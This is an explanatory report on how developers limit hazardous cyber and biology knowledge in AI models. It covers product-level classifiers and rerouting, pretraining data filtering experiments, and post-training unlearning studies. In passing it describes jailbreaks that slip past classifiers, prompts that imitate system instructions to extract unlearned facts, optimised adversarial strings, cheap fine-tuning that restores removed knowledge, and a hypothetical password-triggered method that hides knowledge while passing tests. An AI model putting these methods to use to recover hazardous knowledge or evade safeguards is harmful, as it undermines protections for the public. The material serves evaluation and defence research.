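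The documents for the November models don't settle the question. Anthropic states in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two share the same underlying model and that Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the training section of their system card and earlier ones. These models would be a poor guide to Opus 5.5 in any case, because Anthropic offers Mythos to security teams for its cyber skills and so has much less reason to withhold cyber training from it.

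### One set of weights, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June, show how a model can appear to lack a skill it has. They are the same model, which Anthropic sells under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5, which has cyber safeguards. Anthropic lifted those safeguards in Mythos 5 and at first restricted it to Project Glasswing's partners.

When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic also ran its cyber evaluations with Fable 5 in a mode that blocks such requests rather than passing them on, and the model made no progress on the tasks. This result doesn't show that Fable 5 lacks knowledge of hacking, because Mythos 5 has identical weights and Anthropic considered it the strongest cybersecurity model in the world at the time.

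Rerouting can mislead a tester in a less obvious way, because the answers may be reasonably good. A tester who asked Fable 5 to write exploits and ignored the notices would be measuring Opus 4.8, which Anthropic found to be far behind Mythos 5 at this task, and might conclude that Anthropic had weakened Fable 5's training. The scores for Opus 5 are better evidence of missing skill because Anthropic turned the classifiers off, although the model could still refuse if it had learned to do so in training.

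A jailbreak that gets past Fable 5's classifiers gives an attacker the full skill of Mythos 5, while one that gets past the classifiers on Opus 5 gives only what Opus 5 can do. Withholding training therefore limits what an attacker gains when classifiers fail, as long as Opus 5 remains less skilled than Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours, but that the AISI made progress towards one in a short session.

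### Why Anthropic limits cyber skills

Anthropic's main reason is that hacking skills are dual-use. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it argues that the skills a security team needs to find and repair a vulnerability can also help someone exploit it. It expects attackers to work hard to get around its safeguards, since cyberattacks can make money. It describes the decision not to train Opus 5 on cyber tasks as part of releasing a model that "does not advance the frontier in risky, dual-use capabilities".

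Anthropic tries to block work that helps attackers more than defenders. Opus 5's classifiers let any user look for flaws in source code, the readable form of a program, because developers need to do this to make their software safer. They block the same search in compiled programs because attackers are more likely to do it, as they often don't have the source code. Security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks can get some of these blocks lifted, and since October 2026 the scheme has had three levels of access.

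A less skilled model also needs fewer restrictions, which makes it a better product for most customers. Anthropic expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, partly because Opus 5's allow searches of source code. As the cheaper models caught up, their safeguards became stricter. Anthropic temporarily gave Opus 5.5 a wider safety margin against jailbreaks. According to Constantin, Sonnet 5.5 was the first Sonnet with the kind of cyber restrictions previously reserved for the most capable models, and its riskier requests go to Sonnet 5.

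Opus 5's lack of exploit-writing ability hurts defenders. Lifting the blocks on the model doesn't supply that ability, so in July a defender who needed it had to get access to Mythos 5.

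## Experiments that filter the training data

Moonshot could measure how much hacking skill Kimi K3.1 Pro had lost because it had also trained a version with the cyber data left in. Researchers who study pretraining data filtering make the same comparison from the start of training. They train two models with the same design, size and amount of text, but remove one subject from one model's training data. If that model does worse on the subject, the cause can't be its size, training cutoff or tendency to refuse, because the other model shares them. Testing a single released model can't rule out those explanations.

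The two models never match exactly apart from the filtering, because other text has to replace the removed documents. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic drew the replacement text from a larger pool of documents, while EleutherAI trained its filtered models twice on a small part of the remaining text. Chance also affects training, and at larger sizes researchers have usually trained only one model per version. A clear difference between matched models is still the strongest evidence available that filtering causes gaps in a model's knowledge, but it doesn't show that any company has filtered a model it sells.

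### Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge

Chen and colleagues used a classifier to score each document in the training text for harmful CBRN content. They removed the documents that scored above a threshold and trained models from scratch on the rest. A lower threshold removes more harmful documents, but also more harmless ones.

They first compared several classifiers on artificial documents. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules about CBRN content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents it caught with the share of flagged documents that were harmful, was 0.96 out of 1. Running Sonnet over all the training text would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller model with an F1 score of 0.94.

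Chen and colleagues also tried using the two classifiers in sequence. Models trained on the resulting text scored slightly higher on the test of harmful knowledge than models trained on unfiltered text, possibly because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones on which Sonnet had done so well. A classifier's accuracy on test documents is therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn from the text it lets through.

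With the smaller classifier alone, accuracy on questions from WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues measured the fall against the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing:

- Without filtering: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance
- With filtering: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance
- Reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) ÷ 8.7 = 0.33, or 33%

The filtered model scored 2.9 percentage points lower than the unfiltered one. With lucky guesses excluded, the unfiltered model answered about 12% of the questions correctly and the filtered one about 8%. Chen and colleagues give an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each score, so the relative reduction could be anywhere from about 25% to 41%.

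That fall is probably too large to be noise, but the unfiltered model scored so low that even a perfect filter could have lowered its score by only 8.7 points. Chen and colleagues describe the models as medium-sized without giving a parameter count. They chose the classifier and the threshold after seeing the results, which may make the filter look slightly better than it would on a fresh test.

Scores for prose, code and general knowledge showed no significant drop, and the results for mathematics were noisy. Filters that were too aggressive mainly damaged knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. The study didn't test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge.

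### EleutherAI's Deep Ignorance models

*Deep Ignorance*, published the same month, used an unfiltered baseline model with more hazardous knowledge. EleutherAI trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, and stopped when the unfiltered one could answer about half of WMDP's biology questions.

The filter started with a list of terms that another language model had extracted from dual-use biology papers. In the strong version, EleutherAI removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining text and 9.36% of those in mid-training. The weak version filtered the main text in the same way. In mid-training, it sent the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used to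 train the model.

EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, almost as much as the unfiltered model scored, so it built two stricter versions of the test. One left out every question that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

The filtered models scored no better than chance when they judged each answer separately. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the stricter multiple-choice questions, although circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, lowered those scores further. EleutherAI found no loss in subjects outside biology, common sense or reading comprehension. Given its finding about long answers, some of the 5.8 points by which Anthropic's filtered model still beat chance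 may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests, which filtering can't remove, rather than knowledge of weapons.

EleutherAI then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller body of text. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of dual-use biology text, more than ten times as much as models protected only by post-training methods could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, while circuit breaking had only suppressed it.

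Filtering did not stop the models from using facts supplied in their prompts. Adding circuit breaking did, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt that supplied the facts. EleutherAI tried to reduce the models' knowledge further by mixing deliberately false biology documents into mid-training. This often raised the filtered models' test scores, possibly because the false documents still made them familiar enough with biology to guess better.

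Filtering seems to work better for removing facts than for removing tendencies. Models trained on text without toxic content are sometimes easier to push into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered text. EleutherAI suggests that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or compliant, but can learn a technical fact only from the few documents that contain it.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

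In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. If a magazine article about growing vegetables in water contains one sentence about salmonella, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, but a token filter can remove only the part about salmonella.

In one experiment, researchers removed medical knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. They chose medicine instead of weapons because models small enough for the experiment learn too little about weapons for a test to detect a difference. A classifier marked each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides of it, because "virus" can appear in an article about disease or about computer security. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, the researchers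 also replaced those tokens with a placeholder so the model couldn't read them.

Models learn even from short passages. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. A document filter that tries to catch every such passage also discards a lot of harmless text. They tested this with 521-million-parameter models, removing between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering whole documents did.

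Rathi and Radford measured how badly their filtered models predicted medical text, then calculated how much computing power it would take to train an unfiltered model that did equally badly. For the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, it would take one seven-thousandth of the computing power used to train the filtered model. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

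These ratios can be converted into model sizes. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so the computing power needed for training rose roughly with the square of the model's size. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so in medicine the token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was roughly equivalent to an unfiltered model one 84th its size, or about 21 million parameters. The same calculation for document filtering gives about 330 million.

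The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 30 because it appears to be extrapolated beyond the range of models they trained, the smallest of which had 61 million parameters. But other tests also showed a large effect. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and an AI judge rated far fewer of their answers to everyday health questions as correct. They did slightly worse in biology and not measurably worse in other subjects.

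Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse questions on the filtered subject, even though the model knew less about it. After the same refusal training, the model whose medical tokens they had hidden refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

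### What filtering costs in neighbouring subjects

The evidence that unrelated abilities survive filtering is fairly strong. Damage to closely related subjects is the larger concern, and Jerry Wei gave it as the reason Anthropic decided not to rely on broad filters. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured that damage in further medical experiments, with models of 113 million to 1 billion parameters.

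Glarou and Jaggi's document filter removed the most medical fifth of the training text. The filtered models predicted general text slightly better than unfiltered ones did, probably because it made up more of their training data. They gave correct answers to biology questions a lower probability than the unfiltered models did. By that measure, the damage to biology was between a quarter and just over a third of the damage to medicine. Glarou and Jaggi also trained token-filtered models, and the damage to both subjects was about twice as large. A developer who uses token filtering, the more precise method, to remove more of a subject will therefore still damage related subjects. This is consistent with Rathi and Radford, who compared the two methods at equal losses of medical knowledge.

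A filter can discard harmless documents or miss documents it should catch. Many of the documents that EleutherAI removed were benign, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) simulated a severe case of missed documents by labelling only half the training data and letting everything else through. In the subjects targeted for removal, the filtered models still did as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. Most of the ability remained, as one would expect if a model learns most from its first encounters with a subject.

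Roland and colleagues propose a different design, in which separate parts of the model learn most of what the specialised text teaches, and the developer can switch off or delete those parts before release. With half the labels missing, this design reduced the figure from 85% to 60%. It would also let a developer produce both a restricted and a full model from one training run, which would avoid much of the expense of Kyle O'Brien's proposal to keep a separate model for registered biologists.

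### How much fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models look far more fragile than EleutherAI's. At one billion parameters, training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers was enough to bring the filtered model level with the unfiltered one, and large models required no more text than small ones. EleutherAI's models resisted training on roughly 3,000 times as much text.

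The studies defined recovery differently. EleutherAI tested whether a model could answer biology questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted the text of medical papers. Their unfiltered model was trained on educational web pages, so it was also unfamiliar with medical papers, and a filtered model could probably catch up in part by learning how such papers are written. The fine-tuning used a hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, while the filter had removed about four billion tokens at this model size, so the fine-tuning can't have taught the model most of the missing medicine.

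The study by Roland and colleagues supports this explanation. Their unfiltered models had trained on the same kinds of specialist papers that the fine-tuning used, so their performance was harder for the filtered models to match. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens restored less of the removed ability as model size increased.

Glarou and Jaggi made recovery harder by also training against medical text at intervals during pretraining. For a one-billion-parameter model, this raised the number of tokens needed for recovery from 100,000 to 2.09 million, still only 0.01% of the number used in pretraining.

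Even the best result poses little financial barrier, since the AISI later estimated that the computing for one of EleutherAI's fine-tuning runs cost about $50. EleutherAI thinks the text would be harder to obtain than the computing power, because the WMDP questions and their accompanying collections of papers cost more than $200,000 to produce. It also expects that assembling truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise.

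### Filtering viruses out of protein models

The AISI's experiment tested filtering on protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used design, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. They removed all viral proteins from the training data for some versions, and only the proteins of viruses that infect people for others.

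The filtered models predicted viral proteins worse at every size, while their predictions for other proteins hardly changed. Maiwald and colleagues also tested how well each model's ranking of mutation effects matched laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, but by only 0.071, or 36% as much, when the models were trained without viral proteins. For other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

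Filtering reduced the ability to predict viral proteins unevenly across virus families. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for more than three quarters of the loss. The unfiltered model had also predicted retroviruses better than any other family. As in Anthropic's experiment, filtering could remove only what the model would otherwise have learned.

Further training on the removed proteins restored almost all the lost performance. This took less than $80 of computing time for the largest model, and less for smaller models. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) concludes that filtering is "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". The institute notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights.

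Filtering is likely to be more selective for protein models than for language models. Databases record which organism a protein comes from, so a filter can remove viral proteins almost completely and leave the others alone. Text has no such labels, and a single page may mix vaccine research with the history of weapons programmes. Removing all viral proteins also did not worsen predictions about other proteins, whereas removing medical text made language models worse at biology.

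The low cost of restoring the knowledge is also partly specific to proteins, because most of the sequences are in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues did not include the work of finding and preparing them in their estimate. Assembling good text on a dangerous subject may be much harder. But a general language model can read an explanation in its prompt and may be able to reason its way to facts that a filter removed. Both abilities would make filtering less effective, and an experiment on ESM-2 can't measure either.

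The protein results match Rathi and Radford's medical experiments most closely on model size. In both, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew as the models got larger. When fine-tuned, however, larger protein models needed a larger share of their original training data to recover, while larger language models needed a smaller share. This may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, whereas Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more.

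### From small models to frontier models

Roland and colleagues tested this trend across the widest range of language model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They removed text about cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp from the training data and kept text about virology. Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size in the removed subjects, but stayed close to them in other subjects.

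Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on nuclear physics papers mostly by learning how English and scientific writing work, which it can pick up from any text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its improvement has to come from learning physics, and a filtered model can't get that part of the improvement. If this is right, there is no obvious reason for the trend to stop at 5 billion parameters. But they trained only one model per version at 2 billion parameters and above, and they did not test the effect of post-training. They say they haven't checked whether the trend continues at frontier scale.

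The filtered protein models still improved at viral tasks as they grew, and Rathi and Radford's filtered models still improved at medicine. The gap widened because they improved more slowly than unfiltered models. By the earlier calculation, Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model less than a fifth of its size. A filtered frontier model could therefore know far more about a removed subject than any unfiltered model in these experiments.

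Filtering may also be less effective for larger models, which learn more from each example and so could learn more from the few documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the possibility that a model could infer dangerous knowledge from text that a filter rightly approved. Such inference is one suggested reason why Anthropic's narrow filters had little effect, but none of these experiments tested for it.

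The little evidence from developers' larger models is less encouraging than the trend in small ones. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found one implementation of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, the open-weight model for which OpenAI said it had reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters. They caution that model cards often lack the details needed to compare filters. Comparing two frontier models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered would be more informative than extrapolating from small models, but few organisations other than the frontier developers could afford to train such a pair. Moonshot's comparison comes closest, but the company removed the cyber data only late in training.

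## Experiments on unlearning after training

Filtering weapons knowledge out of the pretraining data makes it hard to put back, but the developer must decide what to leave out before pretraining begins and pay for the training again to change that decision. Unlearning starts from a finished model, so it costs far less and can be done shortly before release. Most of the experiments published since 2024 suggest that it works less well than filtering. The unlearned models stop giving the answers in ordinary tests but keep much of the knowledge.

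### What unlearning is meant to do

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, published in 2025, describes the goal as making a model lose the information in one set of text while keeping everything else it knows. Researchers call the text to be forgotten the forget set, and the text that represents the knowledge to be kept the retain set. To make a model unlearn Weghorst's goals, a developer would put the match reports in the forget set and a broad sample of other text in the retain set. The two aims conflict wherever the sets draw on the same knowledge, so the developer also has to decide how much weight to give each aim.

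*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* also finds that researchers define success differently. The strictest definition requires a model equivalent to one trained without the forget set, which is what a perfect filter would produce. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this exact unlearning in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. Work on dangerous knowledge often aims only for a model that won't produce the material, which a method can achieve while leaving all the knowledge in the weights.

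One family of methods lowers the probability of particular answers. Ordinary training makes the words of a text more probable, and gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, does the reverse on the forget set. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty et al., 2026) reports that this can badly damage abilities the model was supposed to keep. Gradient difference therefore adds normal training on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a more stable alternative that penalises unwanted answers relative to their probability under the original model. A variant, AltPO, also rewards plausible substitutes, so a model might learn to attribute Weghorst's goals to another Dutch forward.

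Another family of methods disturbs the model's internal activity when it processes text about the target topic. The best-known example is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published in 2024 together with the WMDP benchmark.

### How RMU works

As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. RMU trains the model so that hazardous text produces large activations in an arbitrary direction at one chosen layer, which later layers have trouble processing. For harmless text, it penalises any departure from the original activations. The training procedure minimises this quantity:

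L = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² over the retain set

Here h_new and h_old are the activations of the updated and original models, u is a fixed random direction, c sets the target size of the activations, and α sets the weight given to preserving everything else.

RMU makes the model process a whole kind of text badly, rather than training it towards a wrong answer or away from a right one. Its formula has no term for any particular fact. Li and colleagues changed the weights of only three layers, which left anything stored in the other layers unchanged.

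Zephyr-7B's scores still fell sharply, from 63.7% to 31.2% on WMDP's biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cyber questions. (The biology score before unlearning differs a little from the 65.5% given earlier, probably because Li and colleagues revised the set of questions.) With lucky guesses excluded, the model went from knowing about 52% of the biology answers to about 8%, and from about 25% of the cyber answers to about 4%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, showed much the same pattern.

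The damage spread further than the overall MMLU score suggests. Scores for college biology and computer science held up, but those for virology and computer security fell sharply, and RMU removed introductory material in both. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the safety benefit would justify the harm to the model's general abilities.

Li and colleagues also looked for traces of the knowledge inside the model by training a simple classifier to pick the right answer from the activations. They trained it on half the questions and tested it on the other half, and it did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They took this as a sign that RMU had done more than hide the information superficially. But RMU works by scrambling activations, so a classifier that reads them would fail whether or not the facts remained in the weights. Deeb and Roger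 (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that such classifiers do badly even on RMU models from which other researchers have extracted the answers by jailbreaking.

### The relearning test

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal, under which the weights after unlearning should not depend on the erased fact. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead, unlearning should leave it with the same weights, apart from the randomness of training. In information-theoretic terms, the mutual information between the weights and the answer should be zero. If it isn't, some of the information is still in the weights, even if no known prompt brings it out.

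Deeb and Roger devised a relearning test that approximates the definition, since nobody can retrain a model in a world where the WHO was founded a year later. They start with facts, such as the years of events, chosen so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others. They apply unlearning to all of the facts, then retrain the model on some and test it on the rest. If the facts are gone, the retraining can't help the model answer. But if the model has only learned a habit of not answering, retraining on some facts may break the habit for all of them.

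They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. One collection consisted of the years of major twentieth-century events. Another used MMLU questions, with different subjects for retraining and testing. A third was a version of WMDP without the questions that tested skills or shared facts with other questions. Their headline result covers only unlearned models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the material they were meant to keep. They calculated:

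recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining) ÷ (original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining)

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Most of the knowledge therefore survived, although the rate somewhat overstates how much, because it is a ratio of accuracies that include correct guesses. If the original model answered 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is roughly four fifths of the way from 25% to 70%.

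In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about the results, Roger calls current techniques "much closer to refusal training than to information removal". One reader wondered whether the test was too strict. Even if everything about Harry Potter were removed from a model, the reader suggested, the model might be able to infer the missing facts from what remained after a little training on related text. Roger replied that this kind of removal would offer little protection against someone determined to misuse the model. The suggestion is also more plausible for a fictional world, where characters and events explain one another, than for a list of unrelated dates.

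A model can also pass the relearning test without having lost the knowledge. Roger describes a hypothetical method that makes a model forget a subject unless the prompt contains a password. If the method also made the model resistant to retraining, the model would pass the test with the information still in its weights. A high recovery rate is therefore more informative than a low one.

### When the test itself adds information

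Feng and colleagues raised a more serious objection in 2025, arguing that some tests put new information into the model. They demonstrated this with TOFU, a widely used set of questions about invented authors, and Phi-1.5, a small model that could not have known about those authors because it was released before TOFU existed. After training on some of the questions, Phi-1.5 did significantly better on questions about other authors. The invented biographies evidently share patterns that a model can learn, so an unlearned model that improved in the same way would not necessarily have kept any knowledge of the authors.

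Prompts can carry information too. In earlier work that Feng and colleagues examined, researchers used a computer-optimised string of 100 tokens to raise an unlearned model's score on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. Choosing among four options takes two bits of information, so specifying 55% of about 1,300 answers takes:

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

The model had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so each token in the string could hold about 15 bits. All 100 tokens together could hold about 1,500 bits, which was in principle enough to hold the answers.

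That calculation doesn't establish that the string contained the answers. The researchers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions, although the search also used the original model, which could answer many of the others. Feng and colleagues therefore optimised a string on a copy of a small Llama model that had been overtrained on the test, then gave the string to the ordinary version. The ordinary version's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, although it had never undergone unlearning.

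The format of the questions also affected the results. The same kind of optimised string brought an unlearned model almost back to its original accuracy when the researchers read off the most probable answer letter, but helped little when the model had to write out its answer. Retraining tended to need fewer examples when the examples had the same format as the material used for unlearning. Feng and colleagues conclude that existing tests may make unlearning look better or worse than it is.

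Feng and colleagues' objection weakens some of the evidence that knowledge survives, but not all of it. They cite an RMU model that scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions, then 62.4% after further training on only five examples from the retain set. The original model had scored 64.4%. Five examples of material the model was supposed to keep could hardly have taught it hundreds of biology answers, and Feng and colleagues accept this result as a sign of weak unlearning. Deeb and Roger had also tried to prevent the problem by choosing facts that don't reveal one another, and they checked this directly with randomly generated birthdays. Regularities like those in TOFU might explain part of the improvement in Deeb and Roger's other collections, but probably not a return to nearly the original accuracy.

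A better control is a filtered model, which never learned the material. If retraining teaches the answers from scratch, a filtered model should catch up as quickly as an unlearned one. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes such a comparison, made with the company AE Studio. The researchers gave models a small amount of further training on the removed subjects. The filtered model resisted relearning well, as did GRAM, the design with removable parts that Roland and colleagues tested. The unlearned model recovered easily, and Anthropic concludes that unlearning "only suppressed the knowledge". The study measured how well the models predicted text, which is less direct than asking them questions. But the comparison addresses Feng and colleagues' main worry, because the extra training gave the filtered model the same information.

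### Cyber knowledge in 23 unlearned models

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked for surviving knowledge without retraining or unusual prompts. Working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, they used publicly available models that had already gone through unlearning on WMDP's cyber questions. In the usual test, such a model chooses A, B, C or D. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each answer. In the football example, this could reveal a model that no longer picks the letter next to Weghorst's name but still gives "Wout Weghorst" a higher probability than the three wrong names.

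According to a Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Yet some unlearned models had scored little better than chance on the usual test.

"Most" could mean little more than half, and guessing would put the correct answer first a quarter of the time. If some of the cyber questions also give away their answers, as EleutherAI found with the biology questions, a model could rank those answers correctly before and after unlearning without knowing anything about hacking. The ranking test is therefore good evidence that many of these models retained knowledge, but it is a poor measure of how much they retained.

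The other nine models may not have lost their knowledge either. Shone and Dunlap found that the methods whose effects generalised best seemed to work like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Here the trigger is text about cybersecurity, which disrupts the model's internal processing. 新智元 reports that the methods with the most impressive scores on the usual test worked this way. RMU's formula specifies a similar disruption, and a badly disrupted model could fail the ranking test too, even with the facts intact.

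Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR seemed to act later in the model. The correct answer appeared to form partway through the layers and was then suppressed near the output. Most of these methods made some neurons that respond to all kinds of text 3 to 50 times stronger, and TAR made such neurons hundreds of times stronger.

The researchers then tested whether these changes caused the failures. In several models, restoring a few dozen of each model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. In models treated with two further methods, K-FADE and CUT, a single consistent shift in internal activity accounted for much of the loss. The correct answer ranked first for 32–47% of the questions with the shift and 72–84% without it.

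Feng and colleagues' objection probably does not apply to the restored neurons. These came from the original model and could have brought knowledge back with them, but a few dozen neurons are unlikely to have stored the answers to many different questions. In a companion study on ordinary facts, removing a single fact meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of 18 facts. Shone and Dunlap conclude cautiously that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

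### Questions about invented authors

Gupta and colleagues, from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studied whether prompts alone could bring out unlearned facts. They used TOFU because its 200 authors are invented, which let them control exactly what the model had learned. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 4,000 questions and answers, then applied six unlearning methods to the same starting model.

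Two of the methods leave the weights unchanged and try to steer the model away from the answers by adding to its prompt. The standard measure is how closely a model resembles one that never saw the forgotten authors. By this measure, both had almost completely failed by the time the forget set reached 20 authors. The other four methods, NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU, change the weights through fine-tuning. On a forget set of two authors, SimNPO scored 0.999 out of 1, NPO and AltPO 0.919 each, and RMU 0.765.

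Gupta and colleagues then tested these four with prompts designed to draw out the forgotten answers, using 40 questions about the two authors and eight styles of prompt. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

| Model | Standard forgetting score (1 is best) | Replies that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
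| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |

SimNPO was almost perfect by the standard measure, but it reduced leaks by only about 13 percentage points.

The percentages probably include some false alarms. A person checked ten of the replies and agreed with the automatic judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak, and in the third it missed a real leak. A model trained without any information about the two authors would also make some plausible guesses, so the leak rate for perfect unlearning would not be zero. The model without unlearning provides only the upper end of the scale, and without the lower end it is hard to tell how much knowledge survives at a leak rate of 75%.

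The leak rate also depended heavily on the type of prompt. Multiple-choice prompts produced leaks in 45–70% of replies, while prompts that claimed authority or imitated system instructions did so in 82.5–90%. Even the style that Gupta and colleagues call direct produced leaks in 77.5–82.5%. Plain translations of the questions into seven other languages produced leaks only 2.95% of the time, though by a different measure. That low rate may not hold for every model, since the 2025 survey cites other studies in which unlearning in one language did not carry over to others.

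Facts that a model learned in pretraining may be even harder to remove. Deeb and Roger found signs that unlearning looks more robust on facts taught in a separate round of fine-tuning, as Gupta and colleagues' facts were. But the Gupta experiment covered two invented people and one small model, so its percentages can't be applied to weapons knowledge in a frontier model.

*ShadowBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a real person, Elon Musk. When researchers applied unlearning to facts about him, the overlap between the model's wording and the correct answers collapsed after one pass through the training data, but a measure of hidden leakage stayed near its maximum until the whole model began to break down. The supposedly unlearned model still named Musk in its reasoning when it solved indirect questions about him. In a related check, a model was told not to mention the name while reasoning,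 and its accuracy on 50 questions it had previously answered correctly fell to 63%, which suggests that it had been using the name to find the answers.

### Methods that aim to erase more

Several research groups have tried to design methods that act on the stored knowledge itself. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) agrees that earlier techniques suppress a model's outputs while its internal states keep the information. It proposes PARS, which trains the model during unlearning against classifiers meant to detect the forgotten knowledge in those internal states. PARS did better than earlier methods in tests that included relearning and jailbreaks.

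The result is encouraging, but the comparison methods are easy to outperform because models recover almost all the knowledge those methods remove. Training against a classifier may also teach a model to evade that kind of classifier, and experiments on RMU have already shown that knowledge can remain when a classifier finds none. The relearning results are more important evidence for PARS because they don't depend on what a classifier can detect.

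In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026) present another method that they describe as persistent. It selects what to unlearn using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. If dangerous knowledge has its own features, this should do less damage to the model's knowledge of related subjects. Shone and Dunlap's work suggests that this separation may be hard to achieve. In one Llama model, the same neuron helped produce the word "John" for both a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth gospel.

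Earlier claims of durable unlearning give some reason for caution. Roger says that he and Deeb could not reproduce the results of one method that was supposed to withstand fine-tuning, and that other protections of this type failed when the fine-tuning was changed slightly. He still thinks real removal is possible and suggests, among other things, teaching the model so many falsehoods about a subject that it can't distinguish them from facts. But the simplest version of this, training on incorrect answers, was among the methods that failed the relearning test, and EleutherAI had little success with false biology documents in its filtered models.

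Even after complete removal, a model could still use facts supplied in a prompt, as it can after filtering. As Roger notes, removal also can't block bad uses of knowledge, such as a criminal's attack, while allowing good ones, such as a student's hacking exercise.

### Whether developers use unlearning on released models

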